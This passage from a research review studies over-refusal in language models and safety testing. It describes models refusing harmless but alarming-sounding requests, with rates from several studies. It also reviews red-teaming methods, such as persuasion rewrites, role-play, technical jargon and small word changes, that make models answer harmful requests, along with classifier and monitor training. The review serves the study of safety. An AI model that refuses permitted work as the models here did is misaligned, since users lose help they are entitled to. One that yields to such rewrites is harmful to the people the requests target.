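Exact pairing of harmful and harmless requests seems to matter less than resemblance between them. *EVOREFUSE* (2025) combined one set of harmful requests with different sets of alarming but harmless ones. After training on only the harmful requests and their refusals, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused 55% of XSTest's harmless prompts. Adding harmless prompts from OR-Bench, which have no partners among those harmful requests, reduced this to 10%, the rate before training. Adding the paper's own prompts instead reduced it to 7%. These came from an evolutionary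 search that repeatedly rewrites a request and keeps the harmless versions most likely to trigger refusal. On a test made by the same search, the difference was larger, with refusal rates of 44% for OR-Bench's prompts and 25% for the paper's, but that test favors the paper's data.

Pairs may still help a model learn the exact boundary between harmful and harmless requests. In *Safety for Whom?* (2026), adding harmless counterparts to harmful political requests reduced refusals of similar harmless requests from 33% to 4%, while refusals of harmful ones fell from 92% to 88%. None of these experiments compared paired and unpaired harmless requests while keeping the topics, number of requests and response style the same.

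The training objective has a separate effect, but its size varies. The EVOREFUSE experiment also used the same data for preference optimization. Refusals on XSTest fell from 7% to 5%, a much smaller improvement than DCR's, and refusals on one set of jailbreaks fell from 74% to 67%.

Jain and colleagues found that a training objective may reduce over-refusal only with the right data. They trained a model to begin each response with a marker showing whether it would refuse or answer. Without contrast data, the marker slightly raised over-refusal, from 31.8% to 32.9%. With contrast data, the marker lowered over-refusal from 18.2% to 13.3%.

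Developers can also reduce over-refusal without matched harmless requests. *Refuse without Refusal* reports that moving the stock refusal sentence from the start of each training response to the end raised Llama's answer rate on XSTest from 39% to 60%. The requests and explanations stayed the same. If a dataset adds matched harmless requests and also rewrites its refusals, either change could explain a drop in over-refusal.

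The loss of safety also has more than one possible cause. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable while Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that training on Alpaca, which was not designed to resemble harmful requests, weakened refusal in all 21 tests on seven chat models, with a median rise of 22 points in compliance with harmful requests. Some of the safety lost after adding matched examples to a chat model's training might therefore be lost with any helpful examples. Training the same model on an equal number of ordinary helpful examples instead would show how much.

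## What happens when topic, persona, wording and intent are varied together in training?

Most of the experiments on matched harmless requests varied only wording or topic. A few newer datasets also vary the persona, the length of the request or the language. Training on them has greatly reduced some kinds of over-refusal, but their creators rarely tested which feature caused the reduction.

*Safety for Whom?*, by López-Ávila and colleagues, describes one of the most detailed of these datasets. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, an open model, to refuse requests for propaganda, incitement or targeted political persuasion but still answer factual questions about the same elections and institutions, as a civics tutor would need to.

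### Personas and lengths in the harmful requests

The researchers' pipeline divides politics into subtopics and lists several points a user might want to make about each one. It then writes requests for each point from the perspective of different personas, in different styles and paraphrases. It also draws a target length for each request, with a third set to more than 15 words, another third to 8 to 15, and the rest split between 4 to 8 and 2 to 4. After rejecting near-duplicates, the pipeline produces about 40,000 harmful requests.

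However, the pipeline assigns personas only to harmful requests, so half of the possible pairs of persona and intent are missing. Of the 38 personas, 28 are radical, and a model could lower its training loss by refusing anyone who sounds radical. The tests would probably not reveal this, because their harmless requests have no personas either.

A request's length may also indicate its intent. In a religion dataset from the same pipeline, which the researchers have not yet used in experiments, about 62% of the harmless requests written as counterparts to harmful ones have more than 15 words, compared with about 35% of the main harmful requests.

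### Requests without a usable refusal

Each harmful request also needs a refusal to train on. Qwen3-8B writes its own refusals, with an added instruction to refuse, and the guard model WildGuard checks that each response is a refusal. With one attempt per request, 8,009 requests (19.88%) had no accepted refusal. A simpler pipeline would drop these requests, although they may be the hardest and most useful examples.

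The researchers recovered most of the failed requests by retrying, first with the same instruction and then with a stronger one, which left 79 failures (0.20%). They also tried attaching a general refusal from another request to each failed one. Dropped requests are a particular problem for crossed data because, if the failures are concentrated in a few personas or subtopics, the training data can have gaps even when the design covers every cell.

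### Three kinds of harmless data

Four passes of training on the harmful requests alone raised refusals of harmful political requests from 9.47% to 84.75%. The average unsafe-response rate on three general safety tests fell from 26.26% to 0.14%, even though the training data covered only politics. But refusals of XSTest's harmless prompts rose from 2% to 74%, so much of the apparent safety gain probably came from a general tendency to refuse.

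The researchers then added three kinds of harmless data. On these examples, the training loss keeps the model's predictions close to those of the original Qwen3-8B.

The first kind was about 5,000 general requests from an existing dataset. The model refused 15.2% of XSTest's harmless prompts when trained on the dataset's original responses, but 5.2% when trained on responses that Qwen3-8B had written itself and WildGuard had checked. In a second comparison, where the harmful data included the attached general refusals, the rate fell from 25.2% to 4.4%. The unsafe-response rate rose modestly. The model's own responses may work better because they preserve its behavior on text it would produce. But only the new responses were checked, which could also explain the improvement.

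The second kind was a grid of 11,955 harmless requests with dangerous wording, in 18 types. Some cells combine an alarming term with a safe setting, such as "shoot" in competitive games or "targeted killing" in a paper on international relations. Seven types supply 92% of the requests, led by words with two meanings (3,302), while requests about fictional characters number only 65. Adding the grid sharply reduced over-refusal on XSTest, but many of the types match XSTest's own categories, so the result is weak evidence about unfamiliar kinds of harmless request. According to the paper's text, the grid lowered the unsafe-response rate, but according to a figure caption, it raised the rate from near zero.

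The third kind came from pairs of requests about the same subject. In one pair, the harmless request asks what role the Australian Border Force played in a 2020 refugee policy, and the harmful one asks the model to argue that the agency enforced the policy maliciously. The researchers added about 5,000 such harmless requests to the training data and tested the model on 1,539 held-out pairs, whose subtopics came from an earlier version of the pipeline. As noted above, over-refusal fell from 32.94% to 4.16%, so the model answered about 443 more harmless requests. Correct refusals also fell, from 91.88% to 87.72%, so it answered 64 more harmful ones.

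Given these rates, the share of pairs in which the model handled both requests correctly must have risen from between 59% and 67% to between 84% and 88%.

A comparison after 12 passes included a second model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

| Model and training data | Harmful requests in pairs refused | Harmless requests in pairs refused | XSTest (harmless) refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B, without pair data | 90.6% | 53.0% | 13.2% |
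| Qwen3-8B, with harmless pair data | 87.8% | 4.6% | 13.2% |
| DeepSeek model, without pair data | 85.3% | 82.0% | 18.0% |
| DeepSeek model, with harmless pair data | 81.0% | 28.7% | 19.2% |

The pair data had a large effect on similar political requests but did not reduce refusals on XSTest, so the models had not become less sensitive to alarming words in general.

The models may also have learned a new shortcut. In both pairs printed in the paper, the harmless request is a question and the harmful one is a command, such as "Write a compelling argument". If most pairs follow this pattern, a model can do well by answering questions and refusing commands, and the held-out pairs would not reveal this shortcut because they came from the same generator. A better test would include harmless commands, such as "Summarize the policy", and harmful requests phrased as questions.

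### Separating the effects of persona, length and style

The researchers did not retrain with only the personas or only the style variation removed. They did compare the main harmful requests, whose length they had controlled, with the harmful halves of the pairs, whose length they had not. Training on the length-controlled requests produced more refusals of harmful political requests at every length, especially for requests of two to eight words. But the pipeline also wrote the two sets differently, so length control may not be the reason.

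The evidence is narrow in other ways. Every experiment is about politics, most use Qwen3-8B, and only three training mixtures were run with a second random seed. Over-refusal on XSTest differed by up to 8 points between the two seeds.

A factorial ablation would separate the effects of the features by training a model on each combination of design choices. The choices could be whether to vary persona, length and style, and whether to include harmless requests close to the boundary. These four choices give $2^4 = 16$ training sets. The numbers of harmful and harmless examples should be the same in every set, so sets without boundary requests should have ordinary harmless requests in their place. Any feature that varies should vary in the same way among harmful and harmless requests.

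The main effect of persona variation would be the average over-refusal rate of the eight models trained with it, minus the average for the other eight. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs that differ only in their seed, the standard error of that effect is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{8} + \frac{\sigma^2}{8}} = \frac{\sigma}{2}$$

In the two-seed comparison after 12 passes, $\sigma$ on XSTest was at most about 2.3 points. With $\sigma$ at 2.3, the standard error from 16 runs would be about 1.1 points for each main effect and about 2.3 points for an interaction between two switches, measured as a difference between two differences. Two seeds give only a rough estimate of $\sigma$, so some of the runs should be repeated.

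A smaller version would use only the eight training sets with an even number of switches on. It would still separate the main effects from the pairwise interactions, but not all of the interactions from one another. Another training set with personas only in the harmful requests, as in the original dataset, would show whether leaving personas out of the harmless requests makes models refuse harmless questions from people who sound radical.

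### Other datasets that cross several features

*How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* (Martin and Roger, 2026) describes a dataset that crosses persona with intent. The dataset is used to train classifiers to detect cybersecurity misuse. A language model wrote 200 scenarios and ten personas plausible in either harmful or harmless requests. It then generated up to 15 conversations for each combination of persona, scenario and label. After a stronger model checked the labels, 46,623 of a possible 60,000 conversations remained. The experiments did not compare this dataset with an uncrossed one, so the benefit of the design is unknown.

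Crossing personas did not prevent a different shortcut, which was to ignore the question given to the classifier. A classifier trained with a question about cyberattacks also wrongly flagged chemical harms and misinformation. When the researchers changed the question to "Is the user French?", it still answered yes to the kinds of harm in its training data. Because the question had never changed during training, ignoring it had caused no extra errors. Further training on general instructions largely corrected both problems.

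Neuwinger and colleagues varied language, paraphrase and intent together. They turned each original request into three templates in each of 44 languages, with harmful and harmless versions of each template. They fine-tuned models on these requests, then applied preference optimization to the models' own responses. The table shows results for models that had already been trained as chat assistants, tested on separate multilingual requests derived from HarmBench.

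| Model | Harmless refused, before | After fine-tuning | After preference optimization | Harmful answered, before | After both stages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apertus-8B | 10.3% | 13.4% | 6.3% | 10.3% | 1.4% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 23.2% | 13.5% | 6.0% | 2.3% | 1.3% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 2.7% | 28.4% | 19.8% | 21.5% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.5% | 14.1% | 5.3% | 15.9% | 2.0% |

Fine-tuning on the crossed data increased over-refusal in three of the four models, and preference optimization then reduced it in all four. Both Apertus models ended with less over-refusal than they started with, but Olmo ended with about seven times as much, so crossed requests alone evidently do not determine the outcome. Some refusals counted as errors may be reasonable, because human raters agreed with only 65% of the harmless labels, compared with 91% of the harmful ones.

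### Training data for Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has used similar data for classifiers that guard its chat models. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, start from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. For chemical weapons, restricted content includes purifying restricted chemicals, and permitted content includes explaining high-school chemistry. A language model writes requests and responses for each category. Other steps translate or paraphrase them, change the system prompt, or combine several such changes.

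The permitted examples cover three of the four combinations of topic and harm: harmless chemistry, harmless requests on other topics, and harmful requests on other topics, such as planning a bank robbery. The last group is permitted because this classifier is meant to catch only chemical weapons. The restricted examples cover the fourth combination, harmful chemistry.

The researchers tested the permitted examples by removing them while keeping a fixed pool of ordinary harmless text. Including the permitted examples improved the detection of harmful attempts by more than 40%. Removing any one of the three permitted groups also made the classifiers worse, and the most important group differed between the classifier that reads requests and the one that reads responses. This is some of the best evidence that each combination contributes something. But removing a group may also have reduced the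 amount of training data, which could explain part of the decline.

Harmless examples can also be too similar to restricted content. In preliminary experiments, one generator's "harmless" examples resembled the restricted categories so closely that they made the data noisier, so the researchers left them out.

Over-refusal varied widely between versions and subjects.

| Classifier system | Measured on | Refused or flagged |
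| --- | --- | --- |
| Prototype for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Claude.ai traffic | about 44% |
| Improved version for the same weapons | Claude.ai traffic | about 1.74% |
| Chemical weapons only | 5,000 Claude.ai conversations | 0.38 points more than without classifiers |
| Chemical weapons only | Ordinary users' chemistry conversations | 3.4 points more than without classifiers |
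| Chemical weapons only | MMLU chemistry questions | 1.50% |
| Chemical weapons only | GPQA chemistry questions | 26.05% |

The improved version had many more permitted categories, but the researchers also changed the blocking thresholds, the amount of data and the number of transformations. The 0.38-point rise was small, but the same classifiers blocked about a quarter of the difficult chemistry questions. At the same level of protection, larger classifiers generally made fewer of these errors, so the errors came partly from limited ability rather than missing data.

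*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that a successor flags only 0.05% of production traffic. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the figure comes from one month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. The successor uses the same kind of synthetic data but a different design, so the improvement can't be credited to the training data. A check of the chat model's internal activations, which takes little compute, screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a stronger classifier that reads the request and the response together. Anthropic's list of future work includes examples aimed at the exact boundary between allowed and disallowed content.

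### Combinations missing from the training data

Even a large dataset will leave some cells empty, so much depends on whether a model can handle combinations that it never saw in training. Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Risk Minimization*, prove when a classifier can do this under one assumption, which is that each feature affects the input through its own separate term:

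$$p(x \mid z) \propto \exp\left(-\sum_i E_i(x, z_i)\right)$$

Here $x$ is the input, $z_i$ is the value of feature $i$, and $E_i$ is that feature's term. No term belongs to a combination of features. If each value is coded as a one in a list of zeros, an unseen combination is within reach when it equals a weighted sum of seen ones and the weights, which can be negative, add up to 1. For refusal data, this would mean

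$$\text{alarming, harmless} = \text{alarming, harmful} - \text{plain, harmful} + \text{plain, harmless}$$

so three of the four cells would be enough to infer the fourth. In the earlier example with 10 topics, 6 phrasings, 5 personas, 3 levels of stakes and 2 intents, the smallest sufficient number of cells would be $1 + 9 + 5 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 22$, out of 1,800. Mahajan and colleagues also prove that under this assumption alone, nothing guarantees success on combinations outside the reachable set.

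Refusal training does not seem to work this well. One of the WildJailbreak models still refused 54.4% of disguised harmless requests, although its training data covered the other three combinations. The theorem doesn't cover this case because it requires a special training method, and a model trained the ordinary way can treat a missing combination as impossible. The separate-terms assumption is also doubtful for refusal, since a trigger word's effect depends partly on the prompt around it.

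In other fields, training on every pair of features has sometimes been enough for a model to handle new combinations. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks*, trained a simulated robot to put one of four objects into one of four containers and then press one of four buttons, which makes 64 possible tasks. After training on 16 tasks that included every pair of choices exactly once, the robot succeeded 78.2% of the time on the other 48. Training on all 64 gave 78.6%. Smaller training sets did much worse, even though they included every object, container and button. In one series of runs, success on unseen tasks was 0.8% after training on four tasks, 24% after eight and 82% after 16.

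When there were few demonstrations in total, the 16-task set even worked better than the full set, because the robot saw each task more often. But the three choices in these tasks are independent. In a harder experiment, where the robot had to choose a container that it would not need in the second half of the task, Wang and colleagues found that the training data had to cover the relationship between the choices. Refusal may be more like the harder experiment, since a stated purpose can make one request acceptable and make no difference to another.

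Research on images also favors more combinations over more examples of each. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) reports that adding data from familiar combinations did not improve performance on new ones, while adding new values and combinations did. It also proves that two combinations per value are enough to generalize to new combinations if the model's internal representation is a sum of separate parts for each feature. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) finds the same advantage for image generators. However, in *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025), most tested vision models failed on the same pairs of features, such as size and height in one dataset. A good average refusal score on unseen combinations could hide similar failures.

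Varied training may also help with shortcuts the developers did not include. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) fine-tuned a vision-language model, Llama-3.2-11B, on images with many different spurious correlations, mixed with images without them. Accuracy on held-out correlations rose from 39.2% to 68.9%. Neuwinger and colleagues found that safety training improved results in languages missing from the training data almost as much as in those included. These results suggest that some of the benefit of crossed data can spread to values the developers left out, although training on political pairs did not improve results on XSTest, which is evidence against this.

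Tests of unseen combinations are easy to misread. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) argues that many reported successes may come from the design of the benchmark. With pretrained language models, researchers usually can't tell whether a test combination is new, because they don't know what was in the original training data. Refusal researchers can partly avoid this problem by fine-tuning the same model twice, once with examples of a chosen combination and once without. If the two versions handle such requests equally well, the model did not need those examples, regardless of what it had seen before.

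## Which failures do tests find when they vary several features at once?

Tests that vary several features at once have mostly checked for under-refusal. They show that a model may refuse a harmful request in one form and answer it in another. Confirmed failures of this kind are rare in recent models, and automatic scoring can greatly overcount them. The tests reveal little about over-refusal because nearly all their requests are meant to be harmful.

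### One variation at a time

Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) examined ten older test sets in *SORRY-Bench* and found about three times as many requests about fraud as about self-harm. They built a balanced set of 440 harmful requests, ten in each of 44 categories, all phrased as commands. They then rewrote every request in 20 ways, for example in slang, in another language or with a persuasive argument, which added 8,800 requests.

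The table shows how some of the rewrites changed the share of requests that three models of the time answered.

| Version of the request | GPT-4o | Llama-3-70B | Mistral-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original command | 30% | 35% | 67% |
| Question | +2 points | −1 point | −13 points |
| Technical terms | +19 points | +10 points | +16 points |
| Persuasion, five techniques | +52 to +65 points | +27 to +45 points | +5 to +22 points |
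| Tamil translation | +1 point | +34 points | −49 points |

Persuasion had by far the largest effect on GPT-4o, but a persuasive rewrite can also soften a request, so some of the additional answers may have been to milder requests. Mistral handled Tamil poorly, and the scoring counts a useless reply as a refusal, so its result for Tamil is not evidence of caution.

Xie and colleagues applied only one rewrite at a time, so their results can't show what happens when a request combines, for example, technical terms with persuasion. They also measured how well scoring methods agreed with human labels, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. A small language model trained on human labels scored 0.81, while a search for stock refusal phrases scored 0.37.

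### ASTRAL's 420 cells

*ASTRAL* (Ugarte, Valle and colleagues, 2025) crossed several of these variations. Its tool, also called ASTRAL, combines 14 categories of harm, six writing styles and five persuasion techniques into 420 cells. For each cell, GPT-3.5 writes a set number of requests with that category, style and technique. The tool sends them to the model under test, and GPT-3.5 then labels each response safe, unsafe or unknown.

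The generator can draw on requests that produced unsafe responses from GPT-3.5, examples of each style and technique from SORRY-Bench, and recent news from a web search. Using news keeps the requests current and makes it less likely that a model has trained on them.

ASTRAL can use a covering array of 84 cells, one for each pair of category and style, to cover every pair of values. But the researchers filled all 420 cells with three requests each, so their experiments don't show how well a smaller array would work.

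They gave seven models these 1,260 requests and, for comparison, 1,260 requests from BeaverTails, a fixed dataset, balanced across the same 14 categories. ASTRAL's requests produced nearly twice as many unsafe responses. With all three kinds of material, 1,126 of the 8,820 responses were unsafe, or about 13%. The increase over BeaverTails was smallest for Llama 3, at 22%. All seven models date from 2024 or earlier, so the rates don't describe current models.

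The comparison also doesn't show that crossing the features caused the increase. ASTRAL's generator had seen requests that had worked before, and nobody tested the same generator without crossing the features. The judge's labels had matched human labels on 93% of 706 responses, but nobody checked the 1,126 unsafe responses by hand.

Ugarte and colleagues tested every combination of category, style and persuasion technique, but they published failure counts only for each category, style and technique separately. Role-play and technical terms produced the most failures, while the five persuasion techniques differed little. This is compatible with the large effect of persuasion in SORRY-Bench. Every ASTRAL request uses a persuasion technique, so the results can be used to compare techniques but not to measure how much persuasion adds.

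Some of the published example requests are also harmless. One is about how to discipline a child without physical or emotional abuse, and another is about how communities can prevent cruelty to animals. A model should answer both, but the judge receives only the response and counts any refusal as safe, so refusing them would make a model look safer.

### Later tests with ASTRAL

In January 2025, the same team sent a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3-mini 10,080 requests, including a new set with 15 in each cell (Arrieta, Ugarte and colleagues, 2025, *Early External Safety Testing of OpenAI's o3-mini*). They checked every response that the judge had labeled unsafe or unknown and confirmed 87 as unsafe, or 0.9% of the total. In the new set, 29 of the 55 confirmed failures were about controversial politics. The researchers acknowledge that such judgments depend partly on culture and mention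 a response that gave arguments for civilian gun use.

A separate filter appears to have blocked 4,491 of the requests (45%) before they reached the model. The researchers counted all of these as safe, so the low failure rate measures the filter and the model together. If some of the requests were harmless, as in the published examples, some of the blocks were errors, but the researchers did not look for them.

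*o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1* (Arrieta, Ugarte and colleagues, 2025) gave the original 1,260 requests to both models. It confirmed 15 unsafe responses from o3-mini (1.2%) and 151 from the 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 (12.0%). The filter blocked 565 of the requests to o3-mini. Excluding them raises its rate to 2.2%, although the filter may have removed the requests most likely to cause a failure. A third of the requests used slang or uncommon dialects, but these caused only 8% of DeepSeek-R1's failures. Technical terms and role-play caused the most.

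### Small changes to refused requests

*Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (Moshood, Bolante and colleagues, 2026) tested two newer models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The tests started with 97 SORRY-Bench requests about self-harm, discrimination, and violence or other serious harm. Opus 4.8 refused 94 of them and GPT-5.5 refused 93.

A program then made small changes to the requests. It could replace a word with a related one, add or remove an adjective or adverb, switch between the first and third person, paraphrase the request, or name a different identity group. It often made several changes in a row. After automatic checks of grammar and similarity, 1,836 variations remained.

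Three guard models voted on whether each response refused or complied. They flagged 312 cases in which a model had refused the original request but seemed to comply with a variation. Three researchers then checked these cases by hand.

| Result of the human check | Cases |
| --- | --- |
| The variation was no longer harmful | 159 |
| Harmfulness was unclear, or the researchers could not agree | 65 |
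| The variation was still harmful | 88 |
| The variation was still harmful and the model really complied | 19 |

The last row is part of the row above it. Only 19 of the 312 apparent failures (6%) were real, eight from Opus 4.8 and eleven from GPT-5.5. These confirmed failures make up about 0.6% of the models' 3,417 responses to variations of requests they had originally refused.

The variations had seemed sound because 89% of a sample of 150 that the researchers checked were still harmful. But a model that judges intent well will refuse most of the harmful ones and answer many of the harmless ones, so these faulty tests are overrepresented among the apparent failures. If 11% of the 3,417 tests were faulty, about 376 were, more than enough to produce the 159 false alarms. In those 159 cases, a model that switched from refusing to answering was probably behaving correctly.

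The true number of failures could be higher than 19, because nobody checked the responses that the guard models labeled as refusals. The researchers also agreed with each other only moderately, scoring 0.56 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

Moshood and colleagues also checked whether the requests tested the developers' safety claims. They found 56 relevant claims in the two models' system cards. Prompts could test 29 of these, but the 97 requests covered only 17. A test set can therefore include a category of harm without testing a particular claim about it.

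### Searching for failures

ASTRAL tests a set of cells fixed in advance, while a guided search uses the results so far to choose the next tests. Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications*.

The basic method, STELLAR, starts with 20 random combinations of features. One language model writes a request for each combination, and another scores the responses from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe). The program keeps the combinations with the lowest scores, mixes and alters them to make new ones, and repeats the process.

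This tends to find many similar failures, so a second version, STELLAR-D, also favors requests that differ from those that caused earlier failures, and regularly replaces some combinations with new random ones. A third version, STELLAR-DS, generates several possible replacements and keeps the one least like the earlier failures.

The researchers tested six models, including GPT-4o and the newer DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for two hours with each method. The table shows averages over all six.

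| Method | Apparent failures per run | Failure types covered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| STELLAR | 207 | 50% |
| STELLAR-D | 115 | 60% |
| STELLAR-DS | 120 | 58% |
| ASTRAL | 82 | 48% |
| Covering array for combinations of four features | 83 | 61% |
| Random combinations | 77 | 65% |

STELLAR found about two and a half times as many apparent failures as ASTRAL or the covering array, but random testing covered the most failure types. Sorokin and colleagues measured this coverage by grouping similar failures from all the methods and drawing equally large samples from each. Equal samples don't reflect STELLAR's larger total, so its full results may cover more types than the table shows.

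The failure counts are probably too high. GPT-4o-mini both guided the search and later decided which responses were unsafe, so the search may have favored requests where the model wrongly judged the response unsafe. The researchers report no human check of the safety failures. A guided search also can't estimate how often a model fails in a cell, because it is designed to return to combinations that have already produced failures. It works better for finding examples to fix.

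### Coverage of internal representations

Another option is to choose tests by the internal activations they produce in the model. *RACC* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a model 100 harmful requests and records its hidden states in several middle layers. It then finds the 64 directions along which these states vary most and treats each as a safety concept. A set of test requests scores higher on coverage if it strongly activates more of these directions, or more pairs of them at once.

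Unlike older coverage measures, RACC does not count every neuron. Adding ordinary harmless prompts to the SORRY-Bench requests raised the average neuron-based score by about 22% but the RACC score by less than 1%. Adding successful jailbreaks raised the RACC score by about 8%, compared with 6% for the same number of other harmful requests. The measure of pairs is less useful for Qwen2.5-7B, one of the three models, because the original requests already covered nearly every pair.

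Wei and colleagues treat harmless prompts as invalid tests, so RACC is designed to give no credit for testing over-refusal. The harmless prompts they used were also ordinary. Harmless requests that sound alarming may have hidden states much closer to those of harmful requests, so RACC might count them as coverage of harm. The method requires access to the model's internals, and the main experiments used three open models with about 7 billion parameters each.

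### Covering different orders

The order of a prompt's parts can matter too. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Robustness using Combinatorial Testing* (2025), Chandrasekaran, Patel and colleagues tested whether GPT-3.5 Turbo changed its answers to multiple-choice questions when the four options were reordered.

Four options have 24 possible orders. The researchers used a sequence covering array, a small set of orders in which any three options appear in every possible sequence. There are 24 such sequences of three, and each order of four options contains four of them, so at least six orders are needed, and six are enough.

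On four exam subjects, testing the six orders found 78% to 100% of the questions on which the model was inconsistent across all the orders. Testers could use the same method to vary the order of a persona, background and a request. This may be useful because Zhang and colleagues found that a trigger word had more effect at the end of a prompt than in the middle.

However, GPT-3.5 Turbo sometimes gave different answers to the same question even when the options were in the same order, so some of the apparent order effects may be random variation. Chandrasekaran and colleagues conclude that testers may need to repeat each combination several times.

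### A harmless twin for every cell

Suppose a tester compares two models on computer security requests, with and without a claim that the user is a security engineer. Each combination of model and condition has 50 harmful requests, each paired with a harmless request that has the same topic, phrasing, persona and stakes. The numbers are invented.

| Result | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
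| Harmful requests answered, no claim | 2 of 50 | 4 of 50 |
| Harmful requests answered, with the claim | 1 of 50 | 4 of 50 |
| Harmless requests refused, no claim | 3 of 50 | 3 of 50 |
| Harmless requests refused, with the claim | 40 of 50 | 4 of 50 |

When the user claims to be a security engineer, model A refuses 98% of harmful requests but also 80% of harmless ones. It is mostly reacting to the claim, much as LLaVA-1.5 reacted to the opening word "Share" in Chen and colleagues' experiment. A test that used only harmful requests would miss this, and A would look safer than model B because it gives unsafe responses 3% of the time and B does so 8% of the time.

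A useful summary for each cell $c$ is the difference between the two refusal rates:

$$g_c = (1 - u_c) - o_c$$

Here $u_c$ is the unsafe-response rate and $o_c$ is the over-refusal rate. A model that ignores intent has a $g_c$ of about zero, however often it refuses. With the claim, A scores 0.98 − 0.80 = 0.18 and B scores 0.92 − 0.08 = 0.84.

Testers should still publish $u_c$ and $o_c$ separately, because different errors can produce the same difference. They should also give the number of requests used to calculate each rate and list filter blocks separately from the model's own refusals. If no sensible harmless twin exists, as for some requests that state a harmful plan, testers should mark that half of the cell as empty rather than give it a rate of zero.

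### How many requests each cell needs

To estimate an error rate $p$ to within a margin $m$ with 95% confidence, a tester needs roughly

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \, p(1-p)}{m^2}$$

independent requests. The formula works poorly when errors are very rare. If $n$ requests produce no errors at all, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$, or roughly $3/n$ for large $n$.

| Goal for one cell | Requests with each intent |
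| --- | --- |
| Estimate a rate near 50% to within 10 points | 97 |
| Estimate a rate near 10% to within 5 points | 139 |
| Rule out a rate above 10%, if no errors occur | 29 |
| Rule out a rate above 5%, if no errors occur | 59 |
| Rule out a rate above 1%, if no errors occur | 299 |

With three requests per cell, as in the original ASTRAL experiment, a cell with no failures could still have a true failure rate as high as 63%. With 15 requests per cell, as in the larger o3-mini test, the limit is 18%. These tests can compare whole categories or styles, but they can't show that any single cell is safe.

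Repeating the same request is less informative than writing a new one. If $k$ responses to each of $r$ requests have a correlation of $\rho$, they are worth about

$$\frac{rk}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

independent responses. With 20 requests, five responses to each and a correlation of 0.7, the 100 responses are worth only about 26. Some repetition is still useful for finding out whether a failure is consistent. When Moshood and colleagues reran the variations behind their 312 apparent failures four times each, the guard models again labeled about 80% of the responses as compliance.

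Testing each of the 420 ASTRAL cells with 97 harmful requests and their 97 harmless twins would take 81,480 requests. A smaller test could start with 84 cells that cover every pair of values, though not every triple, and use 29 harmful and 29 harmless requests in each, for a total of 4,872. The tester could then retest the cells with the most errors using larger samples. The second round should use new requests, because some cells will have looked bad in the first round only by chance.

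## How is the right answer for each combination decided?

Each cell in a crossed dataset needs a correct response, so a developer has to decide which features should change the response. A mistake could teach the model to ignore real evidence of harm, or to trust a claim that anyone can type.

### Features to ignore and features to heed

Spelling errors and irrelevant words should almost never change the response. If a model refuses a gardening question because it contains the stray word "bomb", the model has made a mistake. Developers can train a model to ignore such features by pairing every version of a request with the same response.

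The user's profession, the user's authorization, the stakes and the organization that deploys the model should sometimes change the response. To teach this, the training data must include requests that differ only in one of these features and get different responses. If $r(q, s, c)$ is the right response to request $q$ with surface features $s$ and context $c$, then

$$r(q, s, c) = r(q, s', c) \ \text{ for all } s, s' \qquad \text{and} \qquad r(q, s, c) \neq r(q, s, c') \ \text{ for some } q, c, c'$$

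The second condition holds only for some requests, since a nurse and a student should get the same help with a spreadsheet.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public rules for its models, similarly tells them to be fair by "considering relevant context and ignoring irrelevant details". For example, a proof of the Pythagorean theorem should get the same score whether the student is called Mike or Maria. But when a user says they have lost their job, can't pay the rent and want to know where to buy a rope, the model should respond to the possible suicide risk instead of naming a shop.

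The same detail can be relevant to one request and irrelevant to another. "I have a mental health condition", the sentence in Yildirim's experiment, should not affect help with a spreadsheet, but it may matter to a question about sedatives. In *Challenges of Evaluating LLM Safety for User Welfare*, Kempermann, Macharla Vasu and colleagues (2026) point out that the harm from personal advice on finance and health depends on context. Developers therefore can't sort features into fixed lists of relevant and irrelevant ones that apply to every topic.

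The right answer also depends on which organization deploys the model. *Safety for Whom?* gives the example of a civics tutor and a public-sector assistant that share a model but need different boundaries on the same political topic. If the training data don't identify the deployer, the same request could appear with two contradictory responses, with nothing in the input to show which one applies.

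### One request, four personas, two levels of stakes

Suppose a user asks how to get into a Windows computer when nobody remembers the password. The table gives one defensible set of responses when the user has stated no harmful purpose.

| Persona | Old home laptop | Hospital workstation with patient records |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None stated | Give the steps | Refer the user to the hospital's IT department |
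| IT technician | Give the steps | Give the steps and mention the hospital's procedures |
| Security student | Give the steps | Explain the general idea and suggest a practice machine |
| Nurse | Give the steps | Refer the user to the IT department and explain how to request urgent access |

The persona changes nothing for the laptop but does change the response for the workstation, so persona and stakes interact.

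Reasonable reviewers could disagree most about the hospital technician. One might say that the steps are easy to find online and that a technician may need them quickly. Another might say that a real technician normally has an administrator account, so someone who needs to get around the password is more likely to be an intruder. Even the laptop is debatable, because it could be stolen or belong to the user's partner.

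The eight harmful counterparts are easier to label. If the user wants to read someone else's files without permission, the model should refuse regardless of the persona or the stakes.

### How much an unverified claim is worth

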